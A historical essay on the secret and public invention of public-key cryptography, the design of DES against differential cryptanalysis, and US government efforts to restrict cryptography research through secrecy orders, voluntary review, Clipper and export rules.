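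Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, needed only a short paper to describe the result. The method is easiest to follow with small numbers. The recipient picks two primes, P = 7 and Q = 11, and keeps them secret. He sends the sender their product, N = 77. (Neither prime may divide the other prime minus one, and 7 and 11 pass that test.)

Suppose N is 77 and the message is the number 2. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides the result by N and transmits the remainder, which is 18.

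To decrypt it, the recipient needs two more numbers, which he can work out because he knows the primes:

- P′ is the number for which 7 × P′ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by Q − 1 = 10. It is 3, because 7 × 3 = 21.
- Q′ is the number for which 11 × Q′ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by P − 1 = 6. It is 5, because 11 × 5 = 55.

He then calculates 18^3 = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11, and 18^5 = 1,889,568, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The only number below 77 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, the original message.

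The method relies on a rule that Pierre de Fermat stated in the seventeenth century. If a number is not divisible by 11, its tenth power leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Multiplying by that tenth power therefore doesn't change the remainder, so only the last digit of the exponent matters. Encrypting and then decrypting raises the message to the power 77 × 3 = 231, which ends in 1, so the result has the same remainder as the original message. The same reasoning works for 7, with sixth powers in place of tenth powers.

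The eavesdropper knows 77 and has to find 7 and 11. That is easy for such a small number, but Cocks estimated that the work of factorising N grows roughly with the fourth root of N. Every four digits added to N would then make the eavesdropper's job ten times harder, while encryption and decryption would slow down only a little. Mathematicians have since found faster ways to factorise, so users have had to choose larger primes, but ordinary computers still cannot factorise a large enough N in any useful time.

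The MIT method, called RSA after Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, differs from Cocks's mainly in letting the recipient choose the power to which the message is raised. Cocks always used N. Choosing a small power makes encryption much quicker. Ellis considered Cocks's scheme a special case of RSA and the differences superficial.

### Williamson's key exchange

Cocks explained his idea early in 1974 to Malcolm Williamson, a school friend who had also joined GCHQ. Williamson did not believe it. Singh writes that Williamson took the problem home, against the rules, and spent five hours looking for a mistake. He found none, but came up with a different method.

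*Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, January 1974) describes a version in which a message crosses the line three times. It works like posting a padlocked box. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second padlock and posts it back, the sender removes the first padlock and returns the box, and the recipient opens it. In Williamson's method, adding a padlock corresponds to raising the message to a secret power, and two such powers can be added and removed in any order. The method requires sending three bits for every bit of message.

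His later, simpler method produces a shared key instead of carrying a message. Both sides, and any eavesdropper, know a base and a modulus, say 2 and 11. One side picks the secret number 3 and sends 2^3 = 8. The other picks 4, divides 2^4 = 16 by 11, and sends the remainder, 5. The first side then raises 5 to the power 3, and the second raises 8 to the power 4. Both results leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, and that remainder is their key. An eavesdropper who has seen 8 and 5 has to work out the secret powers, which nobody knows how to do quickly on an ordinary computer when the numbers are large.

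GCHQ's claim to priority is weakest for the simpler method of key exchange, which Williamson (1976) did not describe until 10 August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University had already presented the idea of public-key encryption at a conference that June, though without a practical way to do it. They found the same key exchange during the summer and published it in November. Ellis says Williamson thought of the method long before he wrote it down, and the January 1974 paper uses closely related mathematics. But no released paper shows that GCHQ had the simpler method before the summer of 1976.

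Williamson gave a reason for the delay in his paper. He had come to "doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption" because he could not prove that his method was secure. He conceded that nobody could prove ordinary ciphers secure either, but the lack of proof bothered him.

### An invention GCHQ did not use

Slow computers were a serious obstacle in the early 1970s. Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, although special equipment could be much faster. Ellis had also recognised in 1970 that an interceptor might pose as the recipient and keep the real one out of the exchange. By the end of 1977, many of his colleagues feared that this would make the method unusable.

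Diffie and Hellman saw a larger use for public-key cryptography because they expected businesses to link their computers without having a courier service to deliver keys. *New Directions in Cryptography*, their November 1976 paper, also proposed digital signatures, which Cocks's and Williamson's papers do not mention. Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's students, shares the credit for the public invention of the key exchange. When Scientific American described RSA in August 1977, the MIT researchers offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They received 7,000 requests, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

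Academics also invented a family of schemes that Ellis admitted nobody inside GCHQ had anticipated. Merkle and Hellman based a public-key scheme on the knapsack problem, which is to work out which numbers on a list add up to a given total. The recipient publishes a list, and the sender adds up the numbers that correspond to the 1s in the binary message and sends the total. The recipient can work out which numbers were added because he made the list by disguising an easy one, in which each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined. Codebreakers later found ways to undo the disguise.

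In July 1976 Ellis told his colleagues that the Americans had little idea how to make their concept work, but the Americans found a way about a month later. The agencies quickly understood that they had lost their secret. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's history centre, describes a memorandum titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret", which an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, wrote on 15 October 1976. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler thought that the spread of such knowledge would certainly erode the agency's technical advantage.

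GCHQ did not patent the invention because a patent would have revealed it, and because in the early 1970s its managers doubted that anyone could patent a mathematical method. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted to publish GCHQ's work to block it, but his superiors overruled him. In 1996 a buyer paid $200 million for the company that sold RSA.

Diffie heard a rumour of the British work and travelled to Cheltenham in September 1982 to ask about it. By Singh's account, Ellis paused and then told him that the Americans "did much more with it than we did". In Ellis's own classified memorandum, which Bomgardner quotes, Ellis instead replies that Diffie was the inventor, asks who said otherwise, and declines to discuss the matter. Ellis had an obvious reason to leave a near-admission out of a report to his employers, so Singh's version may well be the accurate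 one.

By then secrecy was protecting very little, and in 1984 GCHQ's managers began to consider going public in the hope of impressing new customers. Ellis wrote his history in 1987. That year Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published his memoir *Spycatcher*, which greatly embarrassed the government, and GCHQ dropped the idea. It finally put Ellis's history on the internet in December 1997, after his death on 25 November. The cryptographer Matt Blaze recommended it to a mailing list on 16 December, in *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997), and mentioned that he had heard intelligence people use the term "non-secret encryption" before. Cocks spoke about the work at a conference on 18 December, according to Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*.

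GCHQ had released retyped copies, and Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, questioned whether they matched the originals. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that the agency later published Ellis's 1970 papers to accompany its director's speech at MIT. Arenth's memorandum is better evidence, because an official of another agency wrote it in 1976 and it refers to Williamson's 1974 paper, which cites both Ellis's and Cocks's. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented the method in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

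There is much less evidence that the NSA discovered public-key cryptography even earlier. Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* cites a censored presidential memorandum about locks on nuclear weapons as evidence that the agency had it in the 1960s. No technical paper comparable to Ellis's has come to light, and Arenth credited Williamson with first describing a method of this kind. As an NSA official, Arenth would probably have known if the agency had invented one earlier, unless very few people there had been told.

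### A cipher for cash machines

While Cocks was writing his note, a team at IBM was designing a cipher for banks. A thief who tapped the line to a cash machine could record the message that triggered a payout and resend it until the machine was empty. The National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST, was looking for a cipher to protect unclassified government data, and IBM offered its design in 1974. The Bureau adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

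The government published the whole Data Encryption Standard (DES) cipher, but IBM would not explain all of the cipher's design. One of the designers eventually explained it in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). The team had known since 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack, and had built DES to withstand it. Nobody published the method until 1990.

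DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves and puts them through 16 rounds. Each round combines one half with 48 bits taken from the 56-bit key, scrambles the result, adds it to the other half and swaps the halves. As in the Lorenz machine, adding two equal bits gives 0 and adding two different bits gives 1.

Eight small tables called S-boxes do the essential scrambling in DES. Each takes in six bits and gives out four. The rest of the cipher only moves bits around and adds them, so without the S-boxes an attacker could write it as a set of simple equations and solve them. The strength of DES therefore depends on the numbers in the tables, and outsiders could not see why IBM had chosen those numbers.

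### Why the key cancels

In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker follows the difference between two messages as DES encrypts them. An attacker who follows only one message gets stuck almost at once, because unknown key bits alter everything that enters an S-box.

Suppose that six bits headed for an S-box are 110010 in one encryption and 000110 in another. They differ in the first, second and fourth places, so their difference is 110100. If the six key bits are 101101, adding them turns the two inputs into 011111 and 101011, which also differ by 110100. Any other key would give the same difference, because the same key bits are added to both inputs and cancel out when the attacker compares them. The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters the S-box without knowing anything about the key.

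An attacker cannot be sure which output difference a given input difference will produce, but he can guess better than chance. There are 32 pairs of inputs with the difference 110100 and 16 possible output differences, so a perfectly even S-box would produce each output difference for two pairs. In the first S-box of DES, only eight of the 16 occur, and one of them, 0010, occurs for eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who guesses 0010 is therefore right a quarter of the time.

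Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, turned this unevenness into an attack.

1. The attacker picks a starting difference and works out its most likely path through the rounds.
2. He gets the target's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages with that difference, and looks for pairs whose encrypted versions differ as the path predicts.
3. Each such pair is consistent with only some values of the key bits in the last round. Wrong values turn up more or less at random, while the right value keeps recurring until it stands out.

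The attacker relies on chance in nearly every round. The probability of following the whole path is roughly the product of the probabilities for each round, so it shrinks rapidly with each added round. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, could break an eight-round version of DES in two minutes on a personal computer. Breaking the full 16 rounds would have taken them 2^58 steps, more than trying all 2^56 keys.

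Biham and Shamir later found a way to skip some of the rounds at both ends. The attack in their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) needed fewer chosen messages, 2^47, and was the first published attack to beat brute force substantially. It was still impractical, because the attacker had to get the machine holding the key to encrypt more than a million billion bytes of his choosing, which would take nearly 40 years at a million bytes a second.

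### What IBM had built in

Coppersmith lists eight rules for the S-boxes. The first set their size, the largest that would let all of DES fit on a single chip in 1974. The second said that no output bit could be too close to a simple sum of input bits.

The other rules made differences between inputs spread and kept the attacker's odds low. If two inputs to an S-box differ in a single bit, or in exactly the two middle bits, their outputs must differ in at least two bits. Certain other pairs of inputs must not give the same output, so the attacker cannot easily make a difference disappear. Of the 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference, no more than eight may give the same output difference, which limits the attacker's chance of predicting that difference to one in four. Further rules governed the wiring between rounds, which sends the four output bits of each S-box to six different S-boxes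 in the next round.

The designers found that an attacker's best option was a difference that enters three neighbouring S-boxes but produces no difference in their output, leaves the next round undisturbed, and then returns. They added a rule specifically to make this pattern as unlikely as they could, which reduced its probability to 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234. A path of twelve rounds needs the pattern to occur six times, which has a probability of about 1 in 1.6 × 10^14, so Biham and Shamir needed roughly 2^47 messages.

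Coppersmith helped design the S-boxes and acknowledged that he had strong opinions about them. But anyone can check the published tables against his rules, and Biham and Shamir had tested the S-boxes' strength before he spoke publicly. In 1990 they found that DES with random S-boxes was very easy to break, so the original S-boxes were clearly far stronger than chance would produce. Even reordering the eight original boxes could reduce the work of breaking DES to about 2^46 steps.

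### Who asked for silence

Coppersmith writes that after talks with the NSA "it was decided" to keep the design rules secret, but does not say who decided. Publishing them would have revealed the attack, which also worked against many other ciphers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reports that IBM told a workshop in 1977 that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information and that the agency had asked it not to discuss this in public. Alan Konheim, another member of the IBM team, explains in O'Reilly's *9.11 The EFS DES-Cracker* that IBM did business around the world and felt obliged to follow the government's wishes.

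It is less clear who found the attack first. Coppersmith says his team knew of it by 1974 and called it the "T attack", but he does not say whether the NSA already knew of it. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* reports that Walter Tuchman, who led the design, told one of the workshops he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about. The Senate committee found that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. Both statements are consistent with the NSA already knowing of the attack and steering IBM towards a defence, but neither proves it.

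The secret lasted 16 years before outsiders published the method, and IBM's team kept quiet for another two. Meanwhile, other designers built ciphers without knowing about the attack they had to resist. The makers of FEAL, a Japanese cipher, presented it as better than DES in several respects. Biham and Shamir could break its eight-round version with fewer than 2,000 encrypted messages. Weak ciphers like this made the secret valuable to an agency that read other people's messages.

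Biham and Shamir also asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES his team had known, but he would not say. The team had not fully prepared for at least one attack, linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. The attacker looks for sums of input and output bits that agree more often than chance. This takes less text than differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker does not have to choose the messages. IBM's second rule, which tested each output bit separately, gave some protection. Coppersmith thought a rule covering combinations of output bits would have given more, but as far as he could remember the team had not used one.

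### Fifty-six bits

Many outsiders suspected that the NSA had put a hidden weakness into the S-boxes. Their criticism of the key length was better founded.

The Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" for DES but had not tampered with the design. The next year the agency's director, Bobby Inman, called the accusation that it had weakened DES "totally false". An internal NSA history, declassified much later, contradicts him. Corrigan-Gibbs recounts that IBM wanted a 64-bit key, the NSA pushed for 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Schneier's *The Legacy of DES* says the agency cut the key by more than half, which is consistent with a comparison to the 128-bit key of Lucifer, the earlier IBM cipher from which DES descended.

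A 56-bit key has 256 times fewer possible values than a 64-bit one. At a workshop in August 1976, the Bureau's officials said their existing equipment would need 17,000 years to try every 56-bit key, but this estimate did not cover purpose-built machines. Most participants thought such a machine would take two to ten years to build and then six months to ten years to search all the keys. Diffie and Hellman calculated in 1977 that a $20 million machine with a million chips could search them all in about a day. The Senate committee reported that most of the scientists it consulted considered DES adequate for at least five to ten years.

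A large network of computers made the first public break of DES in 1997, finding a key in about five months. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a single machine that could find a key on its own. NIST puts the machine's cost at about $130,000 and its average search time at four and a half days. MIT CSAIL's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* puts the cost at $200,000 and reports a demonstration that took 56 hours. At NIST's average speed, the same machine would have taken about 25 minutes to find a 48-bit key and more than three years to find a 64-bit one.

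Critics said the NSA had sabotaged DES and defenders said it had secretly strengthened it, and both were partly right. The S-boxes blocked a shortcut that any good mathematician might have found and used on an ordinary computer. But the key was short enough to find by trying every possibility on a machine that few organisations could afford in the 1970s. Inman later said that the aim was to protect people and companies from their competitors, but not from a country prepared to make a dedicated effort to break the codes. The NSA was applying its "nobody but us" reasoning to a standard that American banks relied on.

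There is no public evidence that the NSA built a DES-breaking machine in those years, although it had the money and the motive. The agency recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, so it presumably believed that ordinary criminals could not break DES. Users could protect themselves by encrypting three times with different keys. Tuchman and the Bureau knew this during the dispute, but the Bureau did not stress it in its public replies to critics.

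The secrecy also made honest work look suspicious. The 1977 workshop judged DES sound, but participants complained that they could not assess it fully without the design rules. When NIST began looking for a successor in 1997, it invited anyone to submit proposals and had outsiders examine them in public.

### The unexplained change to SHA-0

In 1993 NIST issued the Secure Hash Algorithm, which the NSA had designed to produce 160-bit message digests for digital signatures. In 1995 NIST replaced this version, now known as SHA-0, with a slightly different one called SHA-1. The government said the change corrected a weakness but did not say what the weakness was.

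SHA-1 differs from SHA-0 only by a one-bit rotation. Both versions expand sixteen 32-bit words of a message into eighty, making each new word by XORing four earlier ones. In SHA-0, each bit of a new word depends only on bits in the same position in earlier words, so an attacker can plan changes in one position without disturbing the other 31. SHA-1 rotates each new word by one place, which carries a change into the neighbouring position.

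In 1998 the French researchers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on SHA-0 that exploited this separation. Like Biham and Shamir, they followed differences between two messages. They could expect to find two messages with the same digest in about 2^61 steps, while random trials would take about 2^80, roughly half a million times as many. The rotation in SHA-1 blocks their attack, so the NSA probably knew of something similar at least three years earlier, though it has never confirmed that this was the flaw it had found.

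SHA-1 also had weaknesses. Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues published an attack on it in 2005, and in 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest.

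## 1940 to 2000: attempts to restrain outside researchers

IBM kept its attack on DES secret at the NSA's request, but professors, students and magazine editors had less reason to agree to such requests. American officials tried to restrain them with requests, injunctions, secrecy orders, grant conditions and export rules. Most of these methods worked well only on people willing to cooperate or already working for the government.

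### Physicists stop publishing on fission

Scientists themselves made the earliest of these attempts. In December 1938 German chemists discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked American and French colleagues not to publish measurements that would settle the question. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined, and in April it reported about 3.5 neutrons per split (the true figure is nearer 2.5). Within days physicists in Germany wrote to their government about the possible uses of uranium.

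Attitudes changed once Europe was at war. In 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organised a committee under the National Research Council, and American journals began sending it their papers on fission. The committee had no legal power and could only ask authors to delay publication. Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper that year arguing that neutrons could turn common uranium into a new, easily split element, now called plutonium, but the paper did not come out until 1946.

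The effect of the silence is hard to judge. Szilard and Enrico Fermi held back measurements showing that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption in 1941, probably because his graphite contained impurities, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since some German scientists suspected the impurities.

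In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through foreign journals for reactions to a discovery of his and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so the letter may have added little.

### Secret from birth

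The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced voluntary silence with a legal rule. The rule covers all information about making nuclear weapons, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, unlike most government secrets, it is secret without an official having to classify it. In theory, someone who has never seen a secret document could break the law by publishing their own deductions.

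In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, tested the rule. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works from published articles and interviews. He wrote an article about it for the magazine, partly to show how little the secrecy protected. When the magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, the government sued, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He doubted the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, and he feared that mistakenly ruling for the magazine might help another country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

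The injunction lasted less than six months. A researcher working for the defence found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, wrote a letter to a senator that set out much the same ideas as Morland's. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

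### How a secrecy order works

For other kinds of inventions, the government's main legal tool is the secrecy order, which Congress had allowed during both world wars. The coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime orders and released the patents (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*), so Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to keep the system going in peacetime. The law is now in the U.S. Code under *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*.

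1. Patent Office staff screen every application, using a list of sensitive subjects. The 1971 list included chemical weapons, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. The government has released later lists only with almost everything blacked out.
2. Defence agencies inspect the applications that the staff pick out. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order secrecy. No judge has to approve the order.
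3. The order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed every year without limit. In a war or a declared national emergency it continues automatically.
4. An inventor who knowingly discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both, under the U.S. Code's *Penalty* section. He can also lose the patent and any claim to compensation.
5. Once the Patent Office finds that it would otherwise have granted the patent, the inventor can ask the agency for compensation. If they cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more.

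The mildest type of secrecy order lets the inventor use the technology widely but controls its export, while a stricter type requires the patent application to be handled like any other classified document, according to the Federal Register (2025). The Patent Office expects to receive only about five petitions a year to lift an order. Nestor thinks such petitions rarely succeed because inventors can hardly answer an agency's objection without knowing the reason for it.

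Compensation is rare too. In 1980 a House committee called the right to it "more illusory than real". An inventor has to prove a loss on a product he was never allowed to sell. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who had devised a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000 the next year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

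### Two orders that the NSA lost

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its professors. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, records that the order gave no reason, no end date and no indication of how to appeal. Davida and his university protested publicly, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June 1978. That July the patent lawyer Howard Bremer sent a colleague a copy of what was apparently this order. In the *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978), he wrote that his side had not used the formal remedies, and credited the university administration's efforts.

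Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had also applied for a patent in October 1977. Their Phasorphone was a cheap voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio, which they could adapt for telephones. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that several companies were interested. Nicolai and his partners received their secrecy order in April 1978.

The NSA's own experts had disagreed about Nicolai's device. According to a declassified NSA history, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the research directorate and the directorate responsible for protecting American communications both opposed a secrecy order, while the directorate that intercepted foreign communications wanted one. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that the scrambler combined well-known techniques that many public systems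 already used. Bobby Inman, the agency's director, chose to "err on the side of national security", but the Patent Office had to lift the order that October after more protests.

### Who receives secrecy orders now

Most secrecy orders cover inventions by government employees and contractors. New orders nearly tripled to 356 in fiscal 2024, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The Navy requested 168 of them and the Air Force 113, and none of the 356 was imposed on a private inventor.

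| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New, on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The figures for 2025 come from weaker sources. *Your patent sucks* (2026), by the patent attorney Steve Hansen, gives the total and the number for private inventors. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web page evidently updated since its stated date, gives the same two figures and adds the numbers of new and lifted orders. The numbers fit the official total for 2024 exactly.

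Daniel Gross, an economist who studied more than 11,000 secrecy orders from the Second World War, found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view but also slowed inventions that would have built on it. However, a secrecy order only affects people who apply for a patent, so it cannot conceal work that a cryptographer has already published. Nestor argues that patent law has made publishing first easier since 2013 by giving inventors more room to disclose an invention before they apply.

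### The letter of July 1977

Diffie and Hellman had published their paper on public-key cryptography in 1976, so officials who wanted to stop further work needed another law. In July 1977 a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) named Joseph Meyer wrote to the institute, which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that articles on cryptography might break arms export rules, under which encryption counted as a weapon. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Inman denied that the agency was behind the letter, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

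Hellman, Merkle and another of Hellman's students, Steve Pohlig, were due to present new work at an IEEE symposium that October. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), Hellman asked the university's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether they could go ahead. In his memo, Hellman accepted that secrecy about codes had helped to win the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed encryption too and that poor commercial encryption was a threat to national security. He had tried not to interfere with the NSA's work, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid.

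Schwartz concluded that publication was legal. The government's two main sources of secrecy law, an executive order on classified information and the Atomic Energy Act, did not cover outsiders' own research in cryptography. The export law might cover it if read broadly, but a prosecution might then fail on First Amendment grounds. Schwartz said Stanford would defend Hellman in court but could not go to jail for him. He also advised against letting the students speak, because the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal costs. At the symposium, Merkle and Pohlig stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

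### Inman's voluntary review

Inman had become director of the NSA just as Meyer sent his letter. He went to California to ask researchers why they cared about encryption, since he thought governments and drug dealers were almost the only people who bought it. They told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers. He still worried that foreign governments would adopt the new methods. In 1979 he warned publicly that unrestrained discussion posed "a very real and critical danger" to signals intelligence, according to MIT CSAIL.

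A panel of NSA officials gave Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask for voluntary cooperation. He first wanted a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but Congress was trying to free American trade from the Pentagon's restrictions, and his bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's history. That left voluntary cooperation, and in 1980 the American Council on Education brought together a group of nine that included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, provided money for the group.

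The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They proposed instead that authors send the agency a copy of each paper when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would suggest changes and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could ignore the committee's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge of working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

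By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It objected to two and reached an agreement with the authors both times. Wallerstein noted that conditions were unusually favourable because only a few dozen people worked in the field, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewers understood the subject. Objections may also have been rare because researchers had already published the most damaging ideas. The NSA worried most that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through review. The reviews continued for about a decade, until so many people were using cryptography that the arrangement collapsed.

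The NSA had more influence over government-funded research. In 1977 the National Science Foundation had agreed to send it proposals on cryptography for comment. One of these had helped win funding for the work on RSA, but according to the agency's history, it was so general that nobody spotted the danger. In 1980 the NSA objected to new proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of RSA's inventors, and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman feared this would make his work secret. The Foundation funded him anyway, but he had to report any results that might need classifying and could have to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different ones. It already sent the NSA its cryptography papers when it sent them to other experts.

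In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, extended his argument to other sciences. He told a scientific meeting that the Soviet Union had taken most of its new military technology from the United States. He predicted that when the public found out, a "tidal wave" of outrage would bring laws against publishing sensitive work, according to a news story reposted as *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman* (1994). He repeated the warning to Congress but conceded that universities were responsible for only a small part of the loss, Science News (1982) reported. No such laws followed, and in 1985 the Reagan administration decided that basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible and that officials should classify whatever they needed to control.

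Inman later changed his mind about the dispute. He told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments had adopted the new encryption much more slowly than he had feared, so it did less harm to intelligence. After thieves stole parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter, he worried more about poor security in private companies. He said that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available. Hellman still believed he had mostly done the right thing, but admitted that he had decided out of ego and worked out his reasons afterwards.

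### The Clipper chip

By 1993 Americans could easily get strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had released a free program called PGP in 1991. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, a chip named Clipper that would encrypt telephone calls with an NSA cipher called Skipjack. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, so a brute-force search would take about 17 million times as many trials as for DES. In exchange, the government would keep a copy of every chip's key.

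The government planned to split each copy of a chip's permanent key into two parts, neither useful alone, and to give one to NIST and the other to the Treasury. At the start of a call, the chip would encrypt that call's temporary key with its permanent key and send the result in a short block of data, along with the chip's serial number. Police with legal authority to tap the line could read the serial number, obtain both parts of the permanent key and decrypt the call. To prevent users from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not work unless the block contained a correct checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data.

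In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T's Bell Laboratories found that the checksum was too short. It had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks on his own chip until it accepted one, and then send that block instead of the real one. This took about 42 minutes on average on the prototype he tested. The other person's chip would accept the call as normal, but the police would recover a useless key. The NSA replied that nobody would wait that long to make a telephone call, which was fair, but the delay mattered less for email. The trick let users keep the strong cipher without giving the government access, and it did not expose anyone's messages.

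Clipper would probably have failed even without Blaze's findings. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that the American government could tap, and Americans had other ways to encrypt. Few people outside government bought the chip. The NSA declassified Skipjack, Clipper's cipher, in 1998. Biham, Shamir and a colleague soon found an attack that was faster than brute force against 31 of its 32 rounds, but not against the full cipher.

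### Exporting software as a weapon

Export rules gave the government more power over companies than over professors, because companies wanted to sell the same software everywhere. From 1992, a company could get quick permission to export certain ciphers if their keys had no more than 40 bits. Netscape therefore made a 128-bit web browser for Americans and a 40-bit one for everyone else. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Officials later tried export rules on AI models as well.

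Applying the export rules to individuals produced odd results. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years because PGP had spread abroad, and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing the source code of several ciphers, but not a disk with the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into a cipher. The government did not restrict hash functions, but in 1992 it told him that he would need an arms exporter's licence to publish Snuffle. He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the next year that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the court withdrew that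 decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, which left the constitutional question open, as its changes of course had in the cases of *The Progressive* and the Damnjanovics.

The government took more than three years to relax its export controls on encryption. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the list of weapons to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. The government dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export mass-market encryption with keys of any length after a single technical review, and let programmers publish source code online if they notified the government. Industry had complained for years that foreign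 competitors were taking its customers, and the rules did little to stop the spread of free software that anyone abroad could copy. But the rules probably delayed the routine use of strong encryption, and that delay would have helped the NSA considerably.

### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

Software makers had built the weak export ciphers into the protocol that protects web connections, and many left them there after 2000 so that old browsers would still work. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on a cipher, normally a strong one. In 2015 researchers found two ways for an attacker on the network to make them use an export cipher instead.

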